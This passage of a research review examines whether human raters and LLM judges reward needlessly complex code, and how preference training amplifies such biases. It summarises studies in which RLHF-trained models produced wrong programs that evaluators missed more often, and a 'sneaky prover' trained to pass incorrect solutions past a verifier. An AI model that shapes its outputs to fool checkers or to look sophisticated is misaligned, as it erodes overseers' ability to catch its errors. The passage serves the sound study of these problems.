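Developers now collect many more votes on AI-written code, though what the voters see varies. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a code editor add-on that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. Accepting one with a keyboard shortcut counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. The programmer sees the code and has to work with it afterwards, so needless complexity makes that work harder. But the choice interrupts other work and may take only a moment, which leaves little time to look for faults.

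In *BigCodeArena* (2025), people can run the programs before they vote. Many of the requests are for websites, games or diagrams, where the result is easy to see. Voters can also declare both programs bad instead of picking a winner.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 votes from Code Arena, a site where people ask two unnamed models to build a website and then choose the one they prefer. These voters had spent between one and ten minutes using the websites. They judged the finished product, so an elaborate website might win votes, but elaborate code would matter only if it changed how the website looked or worked. Training a model on such votes would therefore do little to keep its code simple, even if every voter hated complex code.

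None of these setups isolates complexity. To do that, an experimenter would have to show programmers two working versions of the same program, such as the nested and unnested functions above, and ask which they would rather receive. Putting the same bug in both versions would test whether complexity makes bugs harder to find.

### How reviewers treat AI-written changes

AI coding agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks with little supervision, now submit pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of those from people. Agents might be expected to do better if elaborate code easily impressed reviewers. Size was one reason for rejection, but many rejections had nothing to do with the code, such as when someone else had already made the change. Other research, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026),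 found that projects merged larger agent-written changes less often than smaller ones.

These figures do not show a preference for elaborate code, but they are a crude test. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 cases that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent's performance. A person may have fixed the agent's change before it was merged, and a rejection may reflect how the project works.

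Studies also disagree on how closely people read AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests were discussed less, even per changed line, and merged much faster.

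Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Review habits are also changing quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but about 14% had none by early 2026, close to the rate for human pull requests.

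Comment counts can overstate how much people check code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Even a long exchange of comments seldom shows why someone approved a change, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such records reveal little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written code.

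*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether reviewers object to needless code from agents. The study compared agents' and people's pull requests in popular Python projects. The agents' changes added about as many lines as the human ones and had similar cyclomatic complexity, so they were no more elaborate by the usual measures.

The difference appeared when the researchers looked for duplication. Agents more often rewrote code that the project already had. To measure this, the researchers used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar things. For each pull request, they took the new function that most resembled one already in the project and recorded how close the match was. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

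Reviewers did not seem to mind the duplication. An automatic classifier found more neutral and joyful language in their comments on agents' pull requests, and less anger and disgust. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers miss the duplication because the code looks plausible.

That may be right, but they measured duplication in only one project and tone across all of them, and they did not check whether reviewers were kinder about the pull requests with the most duplication. People may also express less anger at a machine, or give it short instructions that the classifier counts as neutral. A simpler explanation for the lack of complaints is that a pull request shows little besides the changed lines. A duplicate function can look sensible there, and the reviewer will notice that it is unnecessary only by remembering the original or searching the rest of the project for it.

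## Do language models that judge code favor needless complexity?

Developers often have far more AI-written programs than people can check, so they give some of the work to LLM judges. A judge may have to decide whether a program is correct, which matters most when there are no tests to run. It may also have to choose the better of two working programs. Needless complexity could mislead it in either task, but most of the direct evidence is about judging correctness.

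### A function that is never called

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a program's appearance affects a language model's verdict on it, by changing how programs look without changing what they do. The programs were submissions to beginner contests on AtCoder, a programming competition site. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), the researchers picked 200 problems, each with one correct program and one that gave wrong answers. They deleted all the comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers.

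The six judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each judge read a problem with one program at a time, reasoned about the program and labeled it "correct" or "incorrect".

One of the changes was *illusory complexity*, which Moon and colleagues define as code that makes a program seem more complex without affecting what it does. Their definition covers unnecessary variables, redundant loops, unused data structures and functions that are never called. The experiment used only the last of these. In this example, the program is supposed to add the whole numbers from 1 to n:

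```python
def largest_gap(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    return max(b - a for a, b in zip(values, values[1:]))

def sum_to(n):
    return n * (n - 1) // 2
```

Nothing calls `largest_gap`, so deleting it would not affect the result. The error is in `sum_to`, which uses `n - 1` instead of `n + 1` and so gives 4,950 for n = 100. In the experiment, the added functions came from correct solutions to other contest problems, so they looked like competent code.

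The table compares this change with the other five. Each effect size is the average change in accuracy across judges, languages, and correct and incorrect programs, ignoring whether accuracy rose or fell. The two approximate figures are calculated from the individual results.

| Change to the program | Average change in accuracy (points) | Usual effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comment reading "correct code" | about 16 | More programs accepted |
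| Comments that misdescribe the task | 15.3 | Fewer accepted |
| Comment that a beginner wrote the code | 5.6 | Fewer accepted |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 4.3 | More accepted |
| One unused function | 3.1 | No consistent direction |
| Comment that an expert wrote the code | about 2 | Slightly more accepted by some judges |

A two-word comment affected the judges about five times as much as an unused function. Each accuracy figure comes from 200 programs, so a 3.1-point change is only about six programs.

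The effect has no consistent direction partly because the judges differ. Adding one unused function to a program made GPT-4o accept fewer correct programs in all five languages, by 4.3 points on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more in all five, by 3.6 points. Across all the judges and languages, acceptance fell by 1.4 points for correct programs and rose by 1.4 points for wrong ones, so the judges became slightly worse at telling the two apart but not more favorable overall.

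### From one function to eight

Moon and colleagues then added more functions, using only the Python programs and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. They report the share of wrong programs that the judge correctly rejected, so the share it accepted is 100% minus that figure. With eight functions, for example, it rejected 46.65% of the wrong programs and accepted the other 53.35%.

| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
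|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

The judge accepted 73 of 200 wrong programs when no functions were added and about 107 when eight were added. The number accepted clearly rose overall, despite dips at two and eight functions.

This experiment tests plain and elaborate versions of both right and wrong programs, which few studies of apparent sophistication do. Elaborate wrong programs were still accepted much less often than plain right ones (53.4% against 79.7%). Padding roughly doubled the odds of acceptance for both wrong programs (from 0.57 to 1.14) and right ones (from 3.9 to 8.4), so it seems to have helped programs in general and not to have been especially useful for hiding errors.

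This bonus barely changes overall accuracy. If half the programs are correct, accuracy falls only from 71.6% to 68.0%, because the judge accepts more of the correct programs as well as more of the wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy could miss that the judge now accepts more than half of the wrong programs.

The trend may not apply to other judges. Adding one function had already made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient toward correct programs but GPT-4o stricter. Adding eight might make GPT-4o stricter still, but Moon and colleagues did not test this.

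### Length or complexity?

Moon and colleagues suggest that unused functions affect a program's score in two opposing ways. LLM judges tend to favor longer answers, so the extra code should raise the score. But an unused function is also a kind of noise, which may lead the judge to rate the program as less coherent or complete. The two effects might cancel out with one unused function, and the effect of length might be stronger with several.

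This would reconcile the two results, but it does not explain why eight unused functions wouldn't also create more noise than one. The results by language don't fit a simple effect of length either. One function made the average Python program about 64% longer and the average Java program about 22% longer, so if length were the main influence, leniency should have increased more in Python. Instead, the six judges' average acceptance rate for correct Python programs fell by 4.6 points, and their rate for wrong ones stayed about the same. In Java, the rate for correct programs stayed about the same and the rate for wrong ones rose by 4.3 points.

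The experiment with up to eight added functions also cannot separate length from complexity, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge. With eight functions added, the wrong programs were more than five times as long. Comparing eight short unused functions with a single unused function of the same total length would help, because only the number of functions would differ.

### Long names without meaning

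Random variable names had a more consistent effect than unused functions. When Moon and colleagues replaced names such as `total_sum` with strings of 24 random letters, judges became more favorable in 80% of the combinations of judge, language and type of program. The share of wrong programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted rose by 10 percentage points, averaged over the five languages.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python, they also varied the length of the names from one character to 48. One-letter names made the judge stricter. Names of two or more characters made it more lenient than the original names did, and the effect grew with length. At 24 characters, it accepted 48.2% of the wrong programs, up from 36.5%.

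People would probably react differently. Programmers use names to work out what a program does. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people would find long random names harder to follow, but they did not test human readers.

They suggest that the judge may take long names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication. The judge may instead lose track of the program. In one case they describe, a judge had correctly rejected a program, then reasoned wrongly about the renamed version and accepted it. But one-letter names, which carry no more meaning than random strings, made the judge stricter, so confusion alone can't explain the pattern. Longer names also lengthen the program, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of apparent sophistication.

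### Asking the judge to write tests

A judge that works through examples might be less influenced by how code looks. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases for each problem, with inputs and expected outputs, and then use them to reason about the Python program. The judge never ran the program, so it could still be wrong about its output.

Across the six changes, the average effect on accuracy fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points for wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. Most of this improvement came from changes unrelated to complexity. With the ordinary instructions, adding one unused function raised acceptance by 1.9 points for correct programs and 6.7 for wrong ones. With the test cases, it raised acceptance by 4.0 and 5.2 points respectively, so the average increase rose slightly, from 4.3 to 4.6 points.

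The test cases also lowered the judge's overall accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to about 67%, because the judge accepted only 63.8% of the correct programs instead of 79.7%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise reports that language models often reject correct code and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. A longer judging procedure may therefore make a judge look more careful while causing it to find faults that aren't there. Running the tests would avoid the judge's mistakes about what the program outputs.

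### Are newer judges harder to sway?

Language models that judge code have long missed many errors, even in code that nobody had padded. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight older models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people or by the models themselves. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, still accepted half of the wrong functions. In the experiments by Moon and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted about 40% of the wrong programs before the researchers changed them. As with flawed proofs, judges may accept many wrong programs simply because they miss the errors.

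A more recent audit suggests that presentation still matters, but it varied the description of the answers, not the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges a right and a wrong answer to the same task and changed only a note about the two answers in the judge's instructions. One note described the first answer as "extended, highly detailed" and the second as "concise, to-the-point". Another described the first as a refined revision and the second as an unrefined draft. A third attributed step-by-step reasoning only to the first.

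Two of the judges were small open Qwen models. Zhao and colleagues tested them with the right answer in first place and again with it in second place. From the accuracies in the two orders, it is possible to work out how often each judge chose the first answer, whether or not it was right. These are the results for 2,103 pairs of programs written from a problem description:

| Note about the first answer | Qwen3-4B chose it | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose it |
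|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 58% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 39% | 29% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 52% | 71% |
| Refined revision | 56% | 85% |

A note saying that an answer was long made both judges less likely to choose it, while actual extra code had made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. These results are compatible because a judge may have learned not to reward length but apply that lesson only when someone points the length out. The note also favorably described the other answer as "to-the-point", so the result shows how judges react to a description of length, which may be quite different from how they react to a long program.

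The third judge was a GPT model whose version Zhao and colleagues do not give. It chose the correct program 80% of the time without a note, 70% when a note called that program extended and detailed, and 89% when a note called it refined. They tested this judge only with the correct program listed first, so the word "refined" may have pushed it toward the first program without improving its judgment.

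Qwen3-4B's results are also unreliable, because it gave a usable verdict in only about 44% of cases and its accuracy figures exclude the rest. The more coherent finding is that notes had their largest effects on difficult problems. A note calling the right answer extended and detailed lowered the GPT judge's accuracy from 60% to 46% on the hardest pairs of programs, and from 97% to 89% on the easiest.

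Presentation can therefore still influence newer judges, at least small models and one GPT version. But Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the test with unused functions, so their audit does not show whether newer judges resist illusory complexity better than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

### Choosing between two programs that work

A judge could assess correctness perfectly and still do nothing to keep code simple. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared ways of organizing several AI agents to write programs. Two arrangements could pass the tests equally often even when one produced code that was 50–130% more complex on every measure. Adding agents to plan and criticize the work made the code more verbose, with more branches, but no more likely to be correct.

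Deciding which of two programs is better is partly a matter of taste. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 model judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could predict which of two AI-written answers developers chose. They used about 500 choices from each of three settings: code suggestions in an editor, chat, and edits developers requested.

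They also studied which qualities the choices depended on. For each setting, they wrote ten criteria, such as conciseness, modularity and error handling, and had a language model mark which answer did better on each. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much weight the developers and each judge gave each criterion. This method finds associations in real choices, and the two answers could differ in correctness as well as style.

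In chat, the judges gave more weight to explanations of the code than developers did. A better explanation raised the odds that GPT-5 chose an answer by a factor 1.43 times as large as the factor for developers. Mittal and colleagues summarize the difference as judges preferring longer explanations and people preferring shorter ones. The judges had been instructed to ignore length. A preference for more prose around the code would not necessarily lead a judge to choose a more complicated program.

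The evidence on the programs themselves is weaker. In both chat and edits, Skywork Critic, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for judging, gave more weight than developers to modularity (dividing a program into separate parts). In code suggestions, OpenAI's o3-mini and a small reward model gave more weight than developers to generality. These preferences could favor over-engineering, but no judge differed detectably from developers on conciseness or simplicity.

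The four differences could also be due to chance. With 13 judges and 30 criteria, there were 390 comparisons, and about 20 would cross the usual 5% threshold even if judges and developers had identical preferences. Mittal and colleagues found 35. The difference over explanations is more convincing because four judges showed it and it remained when the researchers pooled all the judges' results.

In one example, the judges leaned toward the simpler program. The task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had stayed at or below that day's price. One program handled the first day separately, and the other handled every day in the same loop. Five of the eight judges that gave consistent verdicts chose the single loop, while the developer chose the program with the separate step. A single case shows little about judges in general, but it shows that a developer may want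 extra code when it makes the logic more explicit.

#### Pairs built to differ in one quality

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, came closer to the comparison that would settle this question. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs, and the two programs in each pair solved the same problem. In 706 pairs, one program was split into functions or modules and the other was not. In another 765, one had many more comments. The remaining pairs differed in readability or in "complexity", which here refers to efficiency (how fast the time and memory a program needs grow with its input) and has little to do with over-engineering.

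The researchers hired 73 experts with computer science degrees and had three of them rate each pair of programs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Two experts rating the same pair differed on average by 1.81 points for modularity and 1.93 for comments, while two people choosing numbers at random would differ by about 1.94. The experts agreed so little that there was hardly a common human preference for a judge to match, and a judge that preferred modular programs would often agree with one expert and disagree with another.

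The models' judgments were also inconsistent. Mokhova and colleagues asked models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that fitted the descriptions. GPT-5 mini chose the program that matched its preferred description in only 25% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%, well below the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, GPT-5 mini made the same choice 63% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 35%.

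A developer therefore can't find out whether a judge favors elaborate code by asking it. A judge may state a preference for few comments and then choose the program with many. In some comparisons meant to be about efficiency, GPT-5 mini chose the less efficient program because it looked simpler, which is the opposite of the mistake expected from a judge that favors complexity.

None of these pairs compares a simple program with a strictly over-engineered one, because dividing a long program into functions can be good practice and extra comments may help a beginner. In a fairer test, the longer program would contain additions with no purpose, such as support for input types that the task rules out, and the judge would be asked which program it would choose to maintain.

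Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and ran new experiments on some of the methods. In one method, a model revises its code in response to a static analyzer, a tool that flags likely problems without running the program. The revisions reduced the number of problems the analyzer flagged, but an LLM judge gave the revised code lower quality scores for every model tested. At least one of the two measures must be an unreliable guide to quality here, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Kadam also warns that judges' bias toward length can distort their readability scores, which developers might otherwise use to penalize needless code.

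## Does training on these ratings make models more elaborate and their errors harder to see?

A biased reward model or judge affects users only when developers train a model on its scores or use them to choose between answers. Either step can turn a slight bias in the scores into a strong tendency in the answers users see. Training can also make answers long and hard to check even when nobody has expressed a preference for such answers.

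### How a slight preference grows

RLHF has two aims that pull against each other. Training should raise the reward, but it should also keep the model close to its starting version, because a reward model's scores are less reliable for answers unlike the ones it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

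average reward − β × drift

Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) the trained model's. Drift is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers, and β is the price of drifting. The model that does best on this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when two answers, A and B, are compared:

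π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp(Δr/β)

Here Δr is A's reward minus B's. For example, answers with jargon won 54.4% of training comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the answer with jargon by exp(1.76), or about 5.8. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the one with jargon ends at about 85% and the other at about 15%.

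| β | Odds multiplied by | Jargon after training, from 50% | Jargon after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 54% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 59% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 85% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 34 | 97% | 79% |

If a model uses jargon in half its answers before training, training with β = 1 makes it use jargon exactly as often as the raters chose it. With β = 0.1, the model's odds of using jargon become the raters' odds raised to the tenth power, so a slight majority among raters becomes a large majority in the model's answers.

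The calculation assumes that jargon is the only difference between the answers, that the reward model reproduces the 54.4% exactly and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real training usually stops earlier. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Training enlarges good preferences in the same way. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 points for being right and 0.18 for jargon. A wrong answer with jargon then scores 0.32 points below a plain right one, and with β = 0.1, training cuts its share of the two answers from 50% to about 4%. The model would learn to use jargon in its right answers without giving more wrong ones. Training would favor wrong answers with jargon over plain right ones only if the reward model gave more points for jargon than for correctness, as some of the older reward models did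 for elaborate formatting.

#### Why the average preference can mislead

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the reward models gave the higher score to the version with jargon in slightly under half of the isolated pairs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such a result does not imply that training on the scores would make jargon rarer, because strong training depends most on the answers with the highest scores.

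Suppose a model gives a plain answer half the time and otherwise picks at random from ten elaborate ones. The reward model scores nine of the elaborate answers 0.2 points below the plain one and the tenth 0.5 points above it. With β = 1, training lowers the share of elaborate answers from 50% to 47%. With β = 0.1, it raises the share to 94%, nearly all of it from the one elaborate answer that scored well.

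Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. If one answer in ten is elaborate and every elaborate answer scores even slightly above every plain one, the selected answer is elaborate 34% of the time when there are four to choose from and 81% when there are 16.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

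The mathematics applies to any feature of an answer, including jargon and complexity, which the experiment did not involve. It also gives developers a reason to look at the highest-scoring answers, where a few elaborate ones may score much higher than the average suggests.

### A few hundred biased comparisons

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced a bias toward bold text and lists from the training data to the reward model and then to the model trained on its scores. This formatting can make an answer look organized without improving it.

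They began with a public set of comparisons and deleted every one that contained the format they were testing. Then they added a small number of comparisons between two versions of an answer that differed only in the format, always marking the formatted version as the winner. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

| Biased comparisons added | Reward model prefers lists | Reward model prefers bold text |
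|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full set had 71,600 comparisons before the deletions, so 0.70% is at most about 500. That is very little data for such a large effect, but it was the reward model's only evidence about the format, and it was all consistent. In ordinary training data, jargon appears in losing answers almost as often as in winning ones, so a few hundred extra comparisons would probably matter less.

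The researchers next used the reward models to train a chatbot, Llama 3 8B. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote five answers, and they trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. They used Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from pairs of answers. The chatbot already used bold text and lists often, and training made it use them even more.

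This happened even with the reward model that was trained on no biased comparisons and scored lists higher in only 51% of the test pairs. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that deleting formatted answers from the training data is not enough. The answers with lists may also have had another quality that the reward model scored highly, such as being more complete.

Repeated training strengthened the habit further. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in three rounds and had the reward model score fresh answers in each. After the first round, which used 20,000 prompts, the model used the formats about as much as one trained on all 60,000 prompts in one pass. After the third, it used them considerably more. A model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that also scores new answers during training, also showed a stronger bias than the model trained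 in one pass.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models exploit formatting because it is easier to change than the quality of an answer. Jargon is also easy to add, but it can make an answer harder to understand, so a reward model might learn to penalize jargon but not lists.

### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

In a 2024 study of programming, Wen and colleagues tested whether people miss more of a model's errors after it is trained, which the experiments on formatting did not measure. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model's programs for 250 problems before and after RLHF. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged whether each program was correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

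After the model was trained, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. The students' verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 47.9% of the programs, up from 29.6%.

Carelessness does not explain the increase. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. They earned up to $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence. Nine of the ten made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

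The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of branching. In one example, the starting model put its main logic in a separate function called `check`, where the evaluators easily found the mistake. The trained model's program for the same problem used nested loops and conditions instead. Evaluators who couldn't follow it relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. It passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

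The reward depended only on whether the code passed two simple tests, like those the evaluators wrote, and the extra complexity was a side effect. No person's opinion of the code entered the training, so the result doesn't show that people reward complicated code, though it is often taken as evidence that they do.

It is also unclear how much the complexity contributed to the missed errors. The students might have missed errors just as often in plainly written programs that passed the same simple tests. Testing this would have required rewriting the trained model's wrong programs in a clearer style, with the errors intact, and having new evaluators judge the rewritten versions.

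When the model had to pass every test to get any reward, it wrote correct programs more often, and the rate at which people accepted wrong ones rose much less than it did under the weaker reward. The weaker reward therefore seems to have caused most of the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

#### The dispute over the study

The same study also tested the model on questions about long stories. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether that choice was right. Training raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

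In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the model had usually received only the beginning of each story. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no story. Neither the model nor the reward models could usually identify the right answer, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

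They then repeated the training with one of the two reward models, but used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the change of model also mattered.

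Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators cannot always check a long source. That is true of some rating work, but their paper did not mention that the stories were shortened, and developers would normally try to give a model the text it is asked about. The result is better read as a warning about rewarding answers that nobody can check than as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

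The programming half has a milder version of the same problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which would make the programs less readable for a reason unrelated to human judgment. They did not repeat the programming experiment or run a new study with human evaluators for either half. The increase in missed programming errors still stands, but it comes from one small model, ten evaluators and a training setup with known faults.

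### Correct answers that people struggle to check

Rewarding correctness alone avoids persuasive wrong answers, but it can produce right answers that are hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, which a program checked.

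The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer, because it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. After about 8,000 training steps, many solutions reached the length limit and accuracy dropped sharply. Solving a problem several ways may have helped the model catch mistakes, and the reward did little to discourage the extra work.

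The researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. People could reliably judge the starting model's solutions but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their performance declined most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful. People might have done better with more time, but raters paid by the task may not have more time.

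No rater or reward model had favored long solutions here. So a chatbot that explains the sum from 1 to 100 in three different ways could have picked up the habit from training on correct answers, even if every rater would have preferred the single explanation that uses fifty pairs.

#### Training solutions to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can check it well enough to spot any errors. To train a model to write legible solutions, they used a small "verifier" model in place of a human reader. The verifier had about a thousandth of the computing power behind the "prover", the model that wrote the solutions.

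In each round of training, the researchers taught the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that had worked once became less likely to work again.

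Training the verifier against a sneaky prover makes it harder to earn reward by looking sophisticated. If impressive notation could raise a solution's score, the sneaky prover could use the same notation in a wrong solution, and the next verifier would learn to discount it, whereas steps that a small model can check are harder to fake.

By the end of training, the helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model, and people judged its solutions just as accurately. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the "legibility tax".

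When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow, and when it was ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable. In later rounds, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

A legible solution can be long. OpenAI's summary includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model solved this in two sentences. After five rounds of training, the prover announced each person's age before calculating it and repeated the relevant fact from the question. An adult may find this tedious, but it leaves the reader very little to fill in.

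*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. Developers first train a solver only to be correct, then train a "translator" to rewrite its solution in a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the result. In the experiments, the system stayed as accurate as before and its solutions became easier to follow. The researchers judged how easy they were to follow by reading examples, and left a study with human evaluators for later.

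### Are current models too elaborate?

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train this reasoning mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The evidence is mixed on whether the best of these models are also the most long-winded, although the experiment with grade-school mathematics might lead one to expect that they would be.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They gave a much weaker model longer and longer opening parts of each piece, asked it to finish the problem each time, and scored the reasoning by how often the model got the right answer. Reasoning that skips steps should score badly, because the weaker model has to supply the missing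 steps itself.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 4th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 10th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 11th |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12th | 2nd |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd | 12th |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7th | 1st |

The most accurate model wrote fairly short reasoning that was among the least useful to weaker models. Across the 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39), though Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were accurate and helpful. Longer reasoning generally helped more (a correlation of 0.68), so a developer who cut length to stop a model from over-explaining could remove steps that a weaker reader needs.

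Length still varied widely, with Gemma-3-12B averaging 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B averaging 5,716. Some of the longer reasoning was repetitive, so not all of the extra length was useful detail.

Roytburg and colleagues also scored the reasoning with two ordinary reward models. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped a weaker model. Training on such scores would do little to reward a model for becoming easier or harder to follow, at least by this measure.

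The weaker readers in this study were small language models, and people may need different things from an explanation. The study also covers the reasoning before an answer, which users often see only in summary or not at all. A model can reason at length and then give a short answer.

The final answers of 2026 models also vary in wordiness. Petrov and colleagues compared models' proofs and found Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at opposite ends of the range, though both solve hard problems. Strong mathematical ability therefore does not require wordy proofs.

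The programming agents that Huang and colleagues studied differed from people mainly in duplicating existing code, not in writing more elaborate code. Preference training is a doubtful explanation for this, because an agent that fails to find an existing function might simply write it again. The comparison of multi-agent systems found that needless complexity can also come from how developers organize the agents.

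None of these 2026 comparisons followed one model through its training, so they cannot show whether ratings caused the wordy proofs or the duplicated code. A direct test would train one copy of a model on human preferences and another only on correct answers, then compare the length and complexity of their correct answers. If both copies became wordier by the same amount, better ratings alone would not fix the problem.

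## Do explanations that impress learners also teach them?

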